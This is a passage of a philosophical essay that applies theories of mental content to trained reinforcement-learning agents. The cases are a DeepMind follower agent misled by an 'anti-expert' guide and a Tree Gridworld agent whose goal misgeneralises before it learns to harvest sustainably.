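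An edit like those in the maze network could separate the two views. Suppose researchers found one signal in the follower's network for its partner's position and another for the next sphere on the route. They could set the route signal to the correct sphere while an anti-expert was in view, and leave the partner signal alone. It would help if the edit worked like a false memory or perception, because the aim is to give the agent the information it lacks and see what it does. If the agent left its partner and went to the correct sphere by whatever path the ground allowed, that would suggest that following had served as a source of information. Following would still be the best prediction of what the unedited agent does, so the two views would disagree about its goal. If the agent stayed with its partner, the two views would agree that it isn't pursuing the correct order, and would differ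 only on whether its following amounts to a goal.

A behaviourist could treat such edits as further situations in which to observe the agent, and MacDermott and colleagues hope to extend their measure to a network's hidden states. That would bring the two views closer, because behaviourists would be accepting that what happens inside the network bears on its goal. However, even a successful edit would not show whether the signal for the next sphere is about the rewarded order or only about the order the partner had demonstrated, because in training the partner's route was always the one that earned points.

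## Content from learning history, and how a representation can be wrong

A frog shoots out its tongue when something small, dark and moving crosses its view. In a pond this is usually an insect, so the frog usually gets fed. It also snaps at small dark pellets, because its visual system responds to them just as it responds to insects. The frog may have mistaken the pellet for food, as we naturally say, or its visual system may have correctly registered "something small, dark and moving". The same question arises for the signal that might direct the follower to its next sphere. Behind an anti-expert, that signal is wrong if it is about the order that earns points, but right if it is about the partner's route.

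An inner state's representational content is what the state is about, and it determines when the state is correct. A state misrepresents if its content doesn't match how things are. Philosophers have argued for decades over the frog's signal because a theory of content has to explain both why the signal is about one thing rather than another and how it can be wrong.

### Why causes alone don't settle content

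The simplest proposal is that a state represents whatever causes it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Teleological Theories of Mental Content* (2004) calls this the crude causal theory: a state R represents that an F is present if and only if the presence of an F causes every occurrence of R. Flies cause the frog's signal, but so does the pellet, so the signal must mean something like "fly or pellet" rather than "fly", which makes the frog right about the pellet. Anything else that sets off the signal becomes part of its meaning in the same way, so the frog can never be wrong.

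The philosopher Jerry Fodor made the disjunction problem famous. If A and B can both cause a state, the problem is to explain why the state means A and is sometimes wrong, rather than meaning "A or B".

Some unwanted causes of a thought don't involve a mistake. If someone asks what kind of animal is called Fido, the question may make you think of a dog. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Causal Theories of Mental Content* point out that you have no false belief, but that a theory still has to explain why your thought is about dogs and not about the question. Seeing a dog raises a similar difficulty, because the light from the dog and the image on your retina also help to cause the thought.

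Defining a representation's content by what it correlates with, rather than by what causes it, still doesn't explain how the representation can be wrong. Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, describe a common usage in machine learning, in which a state represents anything it carries information about. They imagine a person whose glasses flip the image entering her eyes, so that she reaches to the left for an object on her right. Her visual states carry as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so information alone gives no reason to call them wrong. Information alone also doesn't settle which thing a state represents, since a cell in the visual cortex may carry information about an edge in the image, a boundary between two objects and a patch of texture at once.

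In *The Concept of Representation in ML*, Landau and Keren (2026) apply the point to studies that compare neural networks by how similarly they arrange their inputs. Finding that two networks group the same pictures together doesn't show what any of their states represents or when a state is wrong.

### What the follower's signal could be about

Suppose the follower's network has five states, N₁ to N₅, one for each sphere, and the agent heads for sphere 3 when N₃ is active. Nobody has looked for such states, and the network may work in some other way. If it does have them, N₃ could have at least three contents:

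| Situation in which N₃ is active | "Sphere 3 is next in the rewarded order" | "The partner is heading for sphere 3" | "Sphere 3 is next on the partner's route" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Following an expert | True | True | True |
| Alone, repeating an expert's route | True | False | True |
| Following an anti-expert | False | True | True |
| Alone, repeating an anti-expert's route | False | False | True |

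Only the first two situations occurred in training. Because the expert kept disappearing, the agent sometimes ran the route successfully on its own. The middle candidate, which concerns the partner's present movements, was false on those occasions, so a theory that ties content to past success has some reason to reject it. But the partner's route always matched the rewarded order in training, so we can't decide between those two from a record of what accompanied N₃.

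The record does rule out some interpretations that behaviour alone leaves open. One is that the agent is trying to reach the highest point on the map, since nothing in training connected N₃ with high ground.

### Normal conditions and Fodor's answer

One way to allow for error is to count only the causes that operate in normal conditions. Trees normally add one ring a year, so twelve rings mean twelve years, even though terrible weather occasionally prevents a ring from forming. Similarly, a state might mean "dog" because only dogs cause it in good light and at a reasonable distance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Theories of Mental Content* reports Fodor's objection that this leaves unclear why the state should keep the same meaning when the light is bad. For the follower, a difficulty arises even in normal conditions. If those are the conditions of training, they include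 a reliable expert, so N₃ correlates with both the rewarded order and the partner's route.

Fodor's own answer, asymmetric dependence, compares the connections between a state and its causes. Goldstein and Levinstein (2024), in *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?*, illustrate it with a person who mistakes a painted mule for a zebra. If zebras stopped making her think of zebras, painted mules would stop too. But if she learned to recognise painted mules, zebras would still cause the thought. The mule connection depends on the zebra connection and not the other way round, so the thought means "zebra" and is mistaken when a painted mule causes it.

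By this test, N₃ in the follower is about the partner's route, and is accurate. The rewarded order influences N₃ only through the partner, because the agent can't work out the order by itself, so if the partner stopped influencing N₃, the order would too. An unreliable partner would still influence N₃, as it does in the anti-expert experiment. The order's connection with N₃ therefore depends on the partner's connection with it.

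However, the same reasoning would shift the content to causes closer to the signal itself. The partner influences N₃ only through the readings of the agent's laser sensor, and false readings could activate N₃ with no partner there. By this standard, N₃ would be about sensor readings, and the frog's signal would be about the light reaching its eyes. Fodor was aware of this problem, and any version of his theory has to prevent this shift without simply declaring which cause is the right one.

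The main difficulty is to explain why the dependence holds without already assuming what the state means. The explanation can't be that the painted mule causes the thought because the person takes it for a zebra, since taking something for a zebra is itself a state with content. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, attempts to separate the causes that fix content from other causes repeatedly risk assuming meaning in this way. *Setting Asymmetric Dependence Straight* adds that Fodor can't rely on hypothetical cases that satisfy his conditions. The laws that govern a thinker's symbols must actually depend on one another as he claims.

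### What a state is for

Teleosemantics is a family of theories according to which the content of a state depends on what selection or training shaped the state, or the system using it, to do. The heart's function is to pump blood because earlier hearts helped their owners survive and reproduce by pumping blood. A diseased heart keeps this function even if it can no longer perform it. Likewise, if the frog's signal has the function of carrying information about food, it keeps that function when a pellet sets it off. An error is then a kind of malfunction, or at least a failure to do what past signals of that type did when they helped.

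When most of these theorists say what a heart is "supposed" to do, they are stating a fact about history, not making a value judgement. They disagree about which part of the history determines a representation's content.

### Dretske: states that learning puts in control

Fred Dretske's theory fits a trained agent most directly, because it starts from reinforcement learning. According to Buckner (2022), in *A Forward-Looking Theory of Content*, the theory begins with an animal that has many inner states that indicate features of its surroundings, meaning that they correlate with those features. When a behaviour brings a reward in the presence of a certain feature, learning gives control of the behaviour to a state that indicates the feature. Dretske calls this recruitment. The state then has the function of indicating that feature, because that is why learning put it in control.

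When the follower walks to sphere 3 behind an anti-expert, the triggering cause is N₃'s activity. The structuring cause, which explains why N₃ controls walking at all, is the series of training episodes in which the agent earned points by going where these states directed it.

How closely must a state go with a feature to indicate it? Buckner argues that Dretske faces a dilemma here. Writing N for the state and F for the feature, the strict answer is that

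P(F | N) = 1

throughout learning, so N never occurs without F. This narrows down what N can mean, but N can then misrepresent only outside the setting in which the animal learned. Real animals make mistakes while they are learning, and they often go on learning for decades. The looser answer allows P(F | N) to be less than 1. Errors can then occur during learning, but N also goes loosely with many other things. A state that makes a bird peck might go with houseflies, flies, prey and small dark moving specks, all to different degrees, and each of these would be correlated with reward.

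The strict answer causes less trouble for the follower than for animals, because the follower's weights are frozen after training and the anti-expert appears only afterwards. The trouble is that it doesn't settle the content. Let C₃ be the event that sphere 3 is next in the rewarded order, in the direction the agent is travelling, and let D₃ be the event that it is next on the partner's route. In training, these two events occurred on exactly the same occasions, so

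P(C₃ | N₃) = P(D₃ | N₃).

If N₃ picked out the right sphere a hypothetical 95 per cent of the time, both probabilities are 0.95. N₃ indicated neither event by the strict standard, and both equally well by a looser one. No requirement on the strength of the correlation can therefore single out one of the two events.

Dretske discussed a natural case that closely resembles the anti-expert experiment. Certain ocean bacteria can't tolerate oxygen. They contain tiny magnets that align with the earth's magnetic field and guide them down to oxygen-free sediment. If someone holds a bar magnet nearby, the bacteria follow it upwards and die. The magnets misrepresent if their function is to indicate oxygen-free conditions, but they are accurate if their function is to indicate the direction of the local magnetic field. Dretske saw that his theory didn't determine which function they have.

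In 1986 he responded by adding that a state is determinately about a distant feature only if the creature can learn any number of new ways to detect it. If the creature can do this, there is no fixed list of nearer signs that the state could be about instead.

The follower doesn't meet this condition, because it could find the rewarded order only by observing a partner, and with frozen weights it can't learn another method. The agent in DeepMind's small world comes closer, because it moved from following the expert to inferring the order itself. If the same inner states directed both methods, they didn't correspond to "next on the partner's route" throughout.

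Philosophers dispute whether Dretske's condition solves the problem. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the condition also seems to exclude innate perceptual states, and that Dretske apparently dropped it as a general requirement two years later.

### Millikan: the systems that use the state

Ruth Millikan chooses between equally good candidates for a state's content by looking at what the state's users need it to match. She treats a representation as a message between a producer and a consumer that selection or learning has shaped to work together. A beaver that senses danger slaps its tail on the water, and other beavers dive for cover. Diving has helped beavers survive only when danger was nearby, so the splash means there is danger at that place and time.

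In the frog, the visual system is the signal's producer and the mechanism that shoots out the tongue is its consumer. The tongue mechanism's function is to feed the frog. On the past occasions when it fed frogs and thereby helped them survive, the signal coincided with food. The signal therefore means "frog food here now", and it is false when a pellet triggers it.

In the follower, the consumer is whatever part of the network turns N₃ into movement towards sphere 3. Training preserved this arrangement because the movements earned points by taking the agent into correct spheres, which happened when the active state matched the next sphere in the rewarded order. The partner's presence on the same route doesn't explain the reward in the same way, since following a partner to a wrong sphere would have lost the agent a point. So N₃ means "sphere 3 is next in the rewarded order", and it is false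 when an anti-expert leads the agent from sphere 1 to sphere 3.

Millikan's theory also explains why it is useful to treat N₁ to N₅ together. She holds that representations belong to systems in which a change in the representation corresponds to a change in what it represents. For example, the direction and length of a honeybee's waggle dance vary with the location of nectar. The five states correspond to the five spheres in a similar but much simpler way.

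One objection is that this method makes contents absurdly specific. A fly nourishes a frog only if the fly is uninfected and no crow eats the frog first, so the frog's signal would mean "uninfected food with no crow nearby". Millikan answers that it could mean this only if the frog's visual system were sensitive to something that carried information about infections and crows. The rewarded order passes that test in the follower, because the partner's movements carried information about it during training.

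Paul Pietroski's story of the kimu is a stronger objection to Millikan's theory. The kimu are colour-blind until a mutation gives some of them a brain state, B, that responds to red. These kimu enjoy being in B, so every morning they climb a hill to look at the red sunrise or some red flowers. The mutation spreads only because the climb keeps them away from the snorf, predators that hunt in the valley at dawn. On Millikan's theory, B means that there are no snorf around. Yet a kimu may never have seen a snorf, and it will walk into a crowd of them if someone plants a red flag there. Pietroski thinks B obviously represents red.

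Like the red flag, the anti-expert lures the agent away from whatever its earlier behaviour was good for. Millikan accepts what her theory implies about the kimu. She argues that we have to distinguish what a state represents from what causes it. Otherwise no animal could perceive something as food, because nutritional value is invisible. Carolyn Price defends the same conclusion about the kimu by arguing that avoiding predators is a better reason to climb a hill than seeing something red. But seeing red could be reason enough for a kimu that likes it, and a theory of content needn't make behaviour look as sensible as possible.

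The verdict is a little easier to accept for the follower than for a kimu. The follower's network at least received its rewards and penalties as inputs, even if it made no use of them, whereas a kimu may have had no contact with snorf at all.

### Neander: what the state responds to

Karen Neander's theory concerns the causes to which a perceptual system has the function of responding. She proposes that a perceptual state R represents C if:

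1. selection favoured the system for producing R in response to C; and
2. where selection also favoured it for producing R in response to something nearer in the causal chain, it did so because that was a means of responding to C, and not the reverse.

The second condition is meant to rule out the view that the frog's signal represents only light or retinal images. The frog's visual system responds to patterns of light as a means of responding to objects, so its signal represents an object. But the system has never responded to nutritional value as such, and selection can't favour a sensitivity that no frog has had. The signal therefore means roughly "something small, dark and moving". A frog that snaps at a pellet represents it correctly, while a frog with a damaged brain that snaps at an experimenter's hand misrepresents the hand. For similar reasons, the kimu represent red.

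This seems to make the follower accurate. Its network had access to the rewarded order only through the partner's movements, much as the frog has access to nutrients only through how things look. If training favoured the network for producing N₃ when the partner's route led to sphere 3, then N₃ is about the partner's route. N₃ would be wrong if the agent lost track of its partner or misremembered the route, but not merely because the partner went to the wrong sphere.

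The comparison with the frog is imperfect because the rewarded order helped to cause N₃ in training, whereas a fly's nutritional value doesn't cause the frog's signal. The order affected the partner's path, which affected the sensor readings, which activated N₃. With a different order, the expert would have gone elsewhere and a different state would have become active.

Neander's second condition therefore applies to the partner's path as well as to the sensor readings. Points depended on the order, and following the partner earned none in itself, so training arguably favoured responding to the partner as a means of responding to the order. On this reading, Neander's theory and Millikan's both imply that N₃ is false behind an anti-expert. Critics already dispute whether the second condition fits the rest of Neander's theory, and her theory's verdict on N₃ here depends on that condition.

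Her theory gives a clearer answer for a state that tracks the partner's position. DeepMind's auxiliary loss made training favour sensitivity to that position directly, not just as a way of finding the next sphere. A state shaped by this loss would be about the partner's position, and would be accurate even when the agent followed an anti-expert, as long as it kept its partner in view.

The follower could have both kinds of state. Mainstream theories of vision hold that the brain first represents surface features of objects and later represents properties that matter more to survival. The follower's network might similarly represent the partner's position correctly and use it to produce a false representation of the next sphere. This would support describing the follower as having a false belief, but it wouldn't show that correct visits were its goal.

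### Shea: outcomes that feedback has made stable

Under Nicholas Shea's 2018 theory, a system has representations only if it produces some outcome in response to a range of inputs and in a range of conditions. A process such as natural selection or learning from feedback must have stabilised the production of that outcome. The system must also produce the outcome using inner components that stand in useful relations to its surroundings, such as correlation. A plant that closes its flowers only when the temperature changes doesn't respond to enough inputs, but one that also responds to light just qualifies.

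Entering spheres in the rewarded order seems to qualify as such an outcome. The agent produced it both by following an expert and from memory, on varied terrain, and reward stabilised it. The correlation between N₃ and the rewarded order helps explain how the agent succeeded, so Shea's theory, like Millikan's, suggests that N₃ represents the rewarded order.

But the agent also stayed near its partner in a wide range of conditions, and training stabilised that too, if only because it led to correct visits. An outcome can be a function even if it is a means to something else, as pumping blood is a means to survival. In Neander's example, a population of antelopes has an altered haemoglobin that increases their uptake of oxygen. This lets them reach higher ground, where they find richer pasture and so live longer. Selection favoured the haemoglobin for all these effects. Similarly, N₃ helped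 the agent keep to its partner's route, enter the right sphere and gain a point, and a theory of N₃'s function has to specify which of these effects counts.

Some philosophers give up the search for one simple content in such cases. Nicholas Agar suggests that the frog's signal means "small, dark, moving frog food", which includes every property that contributed to selection. By analogy, N₃ would mean "sphere 3 is next in the rewarded order and on the partner's route", and would be false when the agent follows an anti-expert. Karl Bergman accepts that the frog's signal has no determinate content, and compares this to ordinary vagueness. If he is right and the same holds for N₃, there is no fact about whether it misrepresents the next sphere.

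### Does training supply functions?

These applications assume that training gives functions to a network's states, as natural selection does to organs. Goldstein and Levinstein defend this assumption for language models. Weights that reduce a network's errors in training tend to persist, much as traits that increase fitness do. The main difference is that mutations are random, whereas training changes the weights in ways that tend to reduce error. Goldstein and Levinstein argue that this difference doesn't matter to teleosemantics, because both processes set a standard for whether a system is performing normally.

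Teleosemantic theories already allowed functions to come from sources other than biological evolution. Dretske relied on conditioning, and David Papineau also allowed them to come from learning. Justin Garson argues that selection can consist in keeping some things and not others, even if nothing reproduces. His account fits a network whose training repeatedly adjusts one set of weights instead of breeding from a population.

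It is harder to say whose purposes or what kind of success should determine an AI system's function. In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) list three possible sources without choosing between them: the designers' intentions, whatever counts as survival for the system, and the goals of the system and its human users taken together.

In the sphere game, the designers' intentions support two different answers. The DeepMind team rewarded correct visits, but they built the game to study how an agent learns from others, so an agent that faithfully copies a bad route is in one sense doing what they wanted it to be able to do. If "survival" means that weights persist through training, it favours the rewarded order, because the agent's reward depended on its visits to the spheres. The third option is hard to apply to an agent that nobody uses outside research.

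Researchers can rerun training with one thing changed, which gives it an advantage over evolution. When the DeepMind team left out the auxiliary loss, their agents failed to use the partner at all. This is direct evidence that the loss helped produce the network's sensitivity to the partner. The team could also train an agent with a partner that is wrong half the time while rewarding the same order as before. If the agent stopped following, that would confirm that following had persisted because it matched the order. On Millikan's theory, this would be evidence about content, but someone who accepts Neander's would still want to know what N₃ responds to.

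Even a complete training record might not show that N₃ represents anything. According to *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026), teleosemantics can explain what a state represents only if the system already uses its states in an organised way. At the start of training, a network may have nothing that uses N₃ to choose a sphere, so the state and its use have to develop together. That stage is over by the time the agent meets an anti-expert, but researchers would still have to find the state and show that steering depends on it. Landau and Keren recommend this kind of study, which traces how one part of a network affects another.

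Radical enactivists want cognitive science to abandon representations, and often cite the control of movement as a case that doesn't need them. *From Fly Detectors to Action Control* (2022), in *Philosophy of Science*, responds that research on motor and action control with reinforcement learning can be interpreted in terms of representations. This makes it reasonable to look for representations in the follower, but doesn't establish that its network has a state like N₃.

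### A duplicate without a history

Donald Davidson's story of Swampman illustrates a strange consequence of theories that tie content to history. Lightning strikes a swamp and, by coincidence, produces an exact physical duplicate of a living person. Swampman behaves just like the original, but neither evolution nor learning shaped him. On standard teleosemantic theories, his inner states therefore have no functions and hence no content. He would therefore have no beliefs and couldn't be wrong about anything.

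Suppose that, in a similar accident, a random-number generator produced a neural network with exactly the follower's weights. An ordinary copy of the file would not be comparable, because its weights would still result from the original training. The accidental network would follow an anti-expert along the same path, with N₃ active at the same moments. On Millikan's theory, N₃ would be false in the trained network and about nothing in the accidental one, although no test of the two networks could tell them apart.

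Neander defends these theories by suggesting that we attribute thoughts to Swampman out of habit, because in real life anything so well organised has a history of selection behind it. She and Millikan also compare content with water. People once found it natural to imagine water that wasn't H₂O, but discovering what water is showed that there could be no such thing. Papineau replies that teleosemantics concerns what content is in the actual world, so a merely possible Swampman with thoughts wouldn't refute it.

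Shea accepts that Swampman's states have no settled content at first, but holds that they would soon acquire it as he interacted with his surroundings and learned from feedback. This answer works less well for the accidental network if its weights are frozen, because feedback couldn't change how it uses its inner states, although it could still store a route in memory. If engineers resumed its training, those states could gradually acquire functions, even if the network already performed so well that its weights hardly changed.

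Bence Nanay defines functions without history. He proposes that a trait has the function of doing something if doing it *would* contribute to the organism's fitness. If we replace fitness with reward, N₃ has the function of indicating the rewarded order in both networks, because matching that order would earn points. Other philosophers have strongly criticised this account of function. It also makes content depend on benefits that the agent may be unable to obtain, since the follower can't make N₃ match the order when its partner is wrong. On Buckner's account, content depends instead on what an agent tends to track better as it corrects its own errors.

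## Content from the way an agent corrects its errors

Buckner calls his theory forward-looking because it bases a state's content on what the agent would learn next, not on what the state did in the past. An agent that would learn from a run of penalties may therefore already have a state about the rewarded order, even while it gets the order wrong. The follower of the anti-expert doesn't seem to learn from its penalties, but whether it does depends on which changes count as its own corrections.

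### Predict, compare, revise

Buckner builds his theory on one sort of learning. The agent predicts what its senses will deliver next, compares the prediction with what arrives, and changes its representations to make similar errors less likely. His worked example is a model by Mark Gluck and Catherine Myers of the hippocampus, a brain region important for memory. The model is a neural network whose input xₜ is a list of features that other parts of the brain have already extracted, such as feathers or a quacking sound. Roughly,

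zₜ = f(xₜ), x̂ₜ₊₁ = g(zₜ), error = the distance between x̂ₜ₊₁ and xₜ₊₁.

Here zₜ is the activity in the network's middle layer and x̂ₜ₊₁ is its prediction of the next input. Learning adjusts f and g to reduce the error. The next input supplies the right answer, so nobody has to label it. This matters to Buckner because, if a programmer labeled each input that contained a duck, the theory would be relying on the programmer's knowledge of ducks to explain how the network represents them.

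Two pressures shape what the middle layer represents. When similar patterns of features lead to different outcomes, the network can reduce its error by making its responses to them more distinct. Similarly, William James wrote that claret and Burgundy tasted almost the same to him until practice in telling them apart magnified the slight differences. But the middle layer has fewer units than the input, so the network can't keep a separate response for every regularity and merges patterns that predict the same outcomes.

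Over time, a representation tends to move towards a cluster of features that reliably occur together, often because they belong to a natural kind such as ducks. Once it is close, changes that take it further away increase the error, so it tends to return. Its forward-looking content is the property that properly functioning error correction, if it changes the representation at all, is systematically likely to make it indicate better than it does now in the agent's environment.

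This definition allows for mistakes, because F+ can differ from F. For example, a duck representation may respond to plastic decoys today and still be about ducks. The definition also limits the possible contents, since the agent has to be disposed to move towards F+. Dretske's theory struggled to allow for mistakes and limit the possible contents at the same time.

Buckner uses the decoy to answer two objections to the definition. The first is that it looks circular, because it explains content by error correction and seems to explain error by content. The second is that it seems to let a representation's future state cause an error signal now. In the example, the agent takes the decoy for a duck and, from past learning, expects feathers and quacking. When it finds neither, it registers a failure and may give quacking more weight in future. The agent compares only present expectations with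 present inputs, which have simpler contents of their own, so it doesn't need to know what its revisions will lead to.

Where the representation would settle determines its content, so a revision isn't right just because the agent makes it. A wrong revision will usually cause further prediction errors and so won't last.

### Tigers, frogs and ravens

When Buckner's three-year-old daughter first saw a tiger, she called it a big kitty. She had never been any better at telling cats from tigers, so a theory that bases content on a past period of reliable use can't easily explain why she was wrong. Buckner holds that her representation was already about cats, because children like her reliably learn the difference. He accepts that in other cases a child's representation might be developing into one about tigers instead, or be about to split in two, and that a series of unlikely revisions could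 change its content altogether.

A frog that would never stop snapping at pellets is not learning to track flies, so its signal has no forward-looking content, though the signal may still have content of a simpler kind. Buckner's theory covers only content that comes from error correction, which he distinguishes from content that comes from natural selection, simple associative learning, and perhaps language and shared knowledge.

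He also applies it to a long dispute about whether chimpanzees represent what others see. Brian Hare and colleagues found in 2000 that low-ranking chimpanzees tend to take food that a dominant rival can't see. Some researchers conclude that chimpanzees do represent what others see. Sceptics reply that they need only represent the line from another animal's eyes to the nearest opaque object. Both views can explain the data, but an animal that represents seeing should be able to learn new signs of it, including signs that involve no visible gaze.

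Buckner, Thomas Bugnyar and Stephan Reber tested this with ravens, which hide food and take more precautions when a rival is watching. Each raven first learned to watch through a peephole as a person hid food, which it could then steal. Later, the raven hid food with the window covered and a peephole open, while recorded sounds of another raven played next door. It had never hidden food near an open peephole before, and it couldn't see a rival. Yet it behaved as it did when a rival watched through an open window, and differently from when the window was covered and the bird next door couldn't see in.

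Buckner concludes that the ravens' representation was about seeing even before they learned about the peephole. The result is hard to explain if they represented only lines of gaze. But he explains it by saying that they merged two situations that both make theft possible, so they may instead represent the risk of theft. He notes that some sceptics remain unconvinced.

### Errors that the system can detect

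Others had already tied content to the correction of error. Bickhard, in *Interaction and Representation*, requires that a representation can be wrong in a way the system using it can detect. He argues that theories that base content on history don't meet this requirement, because a frog can't compare its present signal with the evolutionary history of such signals. Only an outside observer could make that comparison, so the signal would be wrong only for the observer.

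Bickhard's alternative starts from action. A system that can do several things needs some internal indication of which actions are available and which internal state each would lead to. If it acts and doesn't enter the indicated state, the indication was false, and this failure can influence what the system does next. On this account, the frog represents an opportunity to flick its tongue and eat. Bickhard denies that a network trained only to classify inputs represents anything for itself, since it has no expectations that could fail.

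Dan Ryder made prediction central too. He proposed that individual cortical neurons discover clusters of correlated properties by bringing their inputs and outputs into balance. But as Buckner points out, Ryder derives a neuron's content from the past sources of that balance, so his theory is still backward-looking.

Bielecka and Miłkowski argue in *Representationalism and Rationality* that an error signal is evidence of representation only if it affects some later process that is sensitive to accuracy. A Watt governor keeps an engine at a steady speed, but it can't check whether its measurement is accurate. A more advanced controller could meet this condition by comparing two independent readings and responding when they disagree.

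Bielecka's book on misrepresentation uses coherence, or how well a system's representations fit together, to explain how the system detects errors. *Koherencja drogowskazem prawdy?* ("Is coherence a guide to truth?", 2020), a commentary, suggests that a drive for coherence also guides how a system acquires and revises its representations, and defends this principle against apparent counterexamples. Still, an agent that blamed every penalty on its own clumsiness could coherently keep believing that its partner was reliable, however badly the partner led it.

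### The route that penalties don't correct

Suppose again that the follower's network has a state, N₃, that sends the agent to sphere 3. If the agent would keep following an anti-expert no matter how often it was penalized, N₃ would not come to track the rewarded order, so the theory gives no reason to say that N₃ is about that order.

On Millikan's theory, by contrast, N₃ is about the rewarded order and is false here. Buckner rejects such generous attributions. He argues that a state's content should never go beyond what the agent could at best learn to discriminate.

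The agent's stored route changes during an episode when its partner demonstrates a different one. If this counts as error correction, N₃ tends towards the partner's route, and is accurate when the agent follows an anti-expert. But a system can overwrite a memory without predicting anything or detecting a failure, and nobody has shown that this network compares its expectations with what happens. The auxiliary loss trained the network to predict the partner's position, but the simulator supplied the correct answers, and the loss has no effect once the weights are frozen. Without error correction of the right sort, the agent is in the same position as the frog, and any content N₃ has must come from its history.

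Buckner's idea of merging suggests why the network might have used one state for both the order and the route. With reliable experts, "next in the rewarded order" and "next on the partner's route" predict the same points, so a network with limited capacity gains nothing by representing them separately. James similarly doubted that people would distinguish coldness from wetness if all cold things were wet and all wet things cold.

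An anti-expert finally separates the order from the route. A network that was still learning might then split N₃ into two states, one for the order and one for the route. If it did, the theory wouldn't settle which of the two N₃ was about before the split, and Buckner leaves such cases to future work.

Another argument for misrepresentation, from Bielecka and Miłkowski, is that a rational agent must be misrepresenting its situation if it chooses means that are unlikely to achieve its goal. In their example, Alice waits for a bus without knowing that the service was cancelled the day before. Her false belief explains her waiting without making her irrational. The same reasoning would imply that the follower has a false belief about its partner, but only if we already knew that the follower was rational and wanted to visit the spheres in order. Bielecka and Miłkowski accept that an agent that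 consistently uses ineffective means may be irrational instead.

### Which revisions are the agent's own?

The follower's weights are frozen, but further training among bad guides would presumably teach it to stop following them. Bielecka and Miłkowski observe that many trained networks detect no discrepancies while in use because they no longer change, even if the system that trained them was sensitive to content. A network that constantly updated itself could track its own accuracy. So what the theory implies about the follower depends on whether changes to the weights count as the agent's own corrections.

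It also depends on the world in which those changes take place. *Learning Robust Real-Time Cultural Transmission without Human Data* describes a version of the agent that trained with an expert that was always present. This version scored more points early in training but came to depend on the expert and couldn't solve the task alone. Error correction in that world favoured tracking the expert's current movements. When the expert came and went, it favoured remembering the route or, in the small world, working out the order.

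The table below gives the likely result of different revisions to the follower. Apart from the memory updates, these are predictions, because nobody has continued this agent's training in these ways.

| Revisions that count | What N₃ would come to track | N₃ behind an anti-expert |
|---|---|---|
| Memory updates within an episode | The partner's route | Correct |
| More training with reliable experts | The route and the order, which never differ there | Unsettled |
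| More training with good and bad partners | The rewarded order, if the agent learns to use penalties | Wrong |
| More training alone in a large world | Perhaps nothing, if the agent learns to avoid the spheres | Unsettled |
| Retraining with a reward for copying any partner | The partner's route | Correct |

Retraining with a new reward shouldn't decide what N₃ is about now. If it did, designers could make a past visit to the wrong sphere correct just by changing their plans. Buckner has a reason to exclude such retraining, because the new reward would bring in the designers' idea of success from outside, as the programmer does by pointing out ducks. But the original reward also came from the designers. A defender could count only revisions that the existing reward and learning algorithm would produce, which would allow further training but not a new reward.

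Counting further training creates a problem, however. The system that corrects errors is then the network together with its training algorithm, and the follower no longer has a training algorithm. Two copies of the network could sit behind the same anti-expert, one frozen and one still training very slowly. They would behave identically for a while, yet N₃ might be false in the copy that was still training and accurate, or without forward-looking content, in the frozen one. Someone predicting what the copies will do next year has good reason to distinguish them, but it is less clear that they differ in what they represent now.

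### An agent that learned to spare the trees

Shah and colleagues also studied an agent that never stops learning, so there is no need to ask whether further training would count. In Tree Gridworld, the agent moves around a 10-by-10 grid that starts with ten trees, and earns a point for each tree it chops down. The world never resets. When fewer than ten trees remain, the probability that a new one appears at each step is

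r = max( r_min, r_max · log(1 + n) / log(1 + n_max) ),

where n is the number of trees standing, n_max is 10, r_max is 0.3 and r_min is one in a million. With nine trees standing, r is about 0.29. With one, it is about 0.09, and with none it falls to one in a million. The agent can't chop trees faster than they grow for long, so it does best to leave most of them standing.

The agent ran in 256 copies of this world at once. At first it acted at random and rarely chopped anything, so most grids stayed full. As it improved, its reward rose and the trees became scarcer. It then cut down the last trees in most grids, and its reward stayed close to zero for a long time. If all 256 grids were bare, a new tree would appear somewhere only about once every 3,900 steps. Eventually the agent learned to leave the last few trees alone, and both the trees and its reward recovered. By the end, the grids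 usually held between six and nine trees.

To see how the policy itself had changed, Shah and colleagues tested it at different stages in grids where every felled tree was replaced at once. They measured its affinity for trees as

affinity = (R_π − R_random) / (R_greedy − R_random),

where R_π is its score, R_random is the score of a random policy and R_greedy is the score of a policy that chops as fast as it can. Around the collapse, the agent had a noticeable affinity even for the last one to three trees. The final policy had almost none when there were six or fewer, and much more when there were seven or more. The published curves come from a single run, but runs with other random seeds followed the same course.

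Shah and colleagues point out that until the agent's reward peaked, getting better at chopping had always increased it. The agent's experience therefore fitted a range of goals, from chopping sustainably to chopping as fast as possible. They infer from the destruction of the trees that the goal it was pursuing before it changed its behaviour had misgeneralised.

The forward-looking theory suggests a different description. Suppose a state W sends the agent towards a tree. At the peak, W responded to almost any tree, but learning would later make it respond only when enough other trees were standing. W was already about trees worth chopping in the long run at that point, so the agent misrepresented the last trees as worth chopping, much as the child misrepresented the tiger as a cat. The theory may not strictly apply, because Buckner assigns simple reward learning to a lower tier of content.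 The agent's training corrects predictions of future reward, whereas Buckner's model predicts the next sensory input.

Another version of the experiment makes this description harder to accept. When Shah and colleagues set r_min to zero, the agent again cut down every tree, but nothing grew back and it never recovered. As long as a grid has at least one tree, r is the same in both versions. So two agents, one in each version, could have the same weights, history and surroundings until one of them cut down its last tree. Yet on this description, W would be about long-run value only in the agent whose trees could grow back.

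Buckner could accept this, since his definition makes content relative to an environment. He could also say that both agents have the same disposition to learn, and that a bare grid prevents one of them from showing it. W would then have the same content in both. But E would have to mean an environment that supplies the evidence the agent needs, and we can imagine a helpful environment for almost any learner, so the theory would need some way to limit which environments count.

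### Slow, partial and blocked correction

A hypothetical follower might abandon bad guides only after a million penalties. If it collected penalties about as fast as an expert visits spheres, it would have to follow an anti-expert for more than 40,000 episodes. Its memory doesn't carry over between episodes, so only changes to its weights could add up over that time. Buckner allows learning to take an indefinite time, so this agent's state could have the same content as the state of an agent that learned after ten penalties.

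That is hard to believe if the slow agent's owners will switch it off after a thousand episodes. Any deadline would be arbitrary, but we could say that the more likely an agent is to correct itself within its working life, the more clearly it has an ambitious content. This would make content a matter of degree, which Buckner doesn't propose. It would at least match what experiments can show, because an experimenter who stops after 100,000 penalties can't tell a very slow learner from an agent that will never learn.

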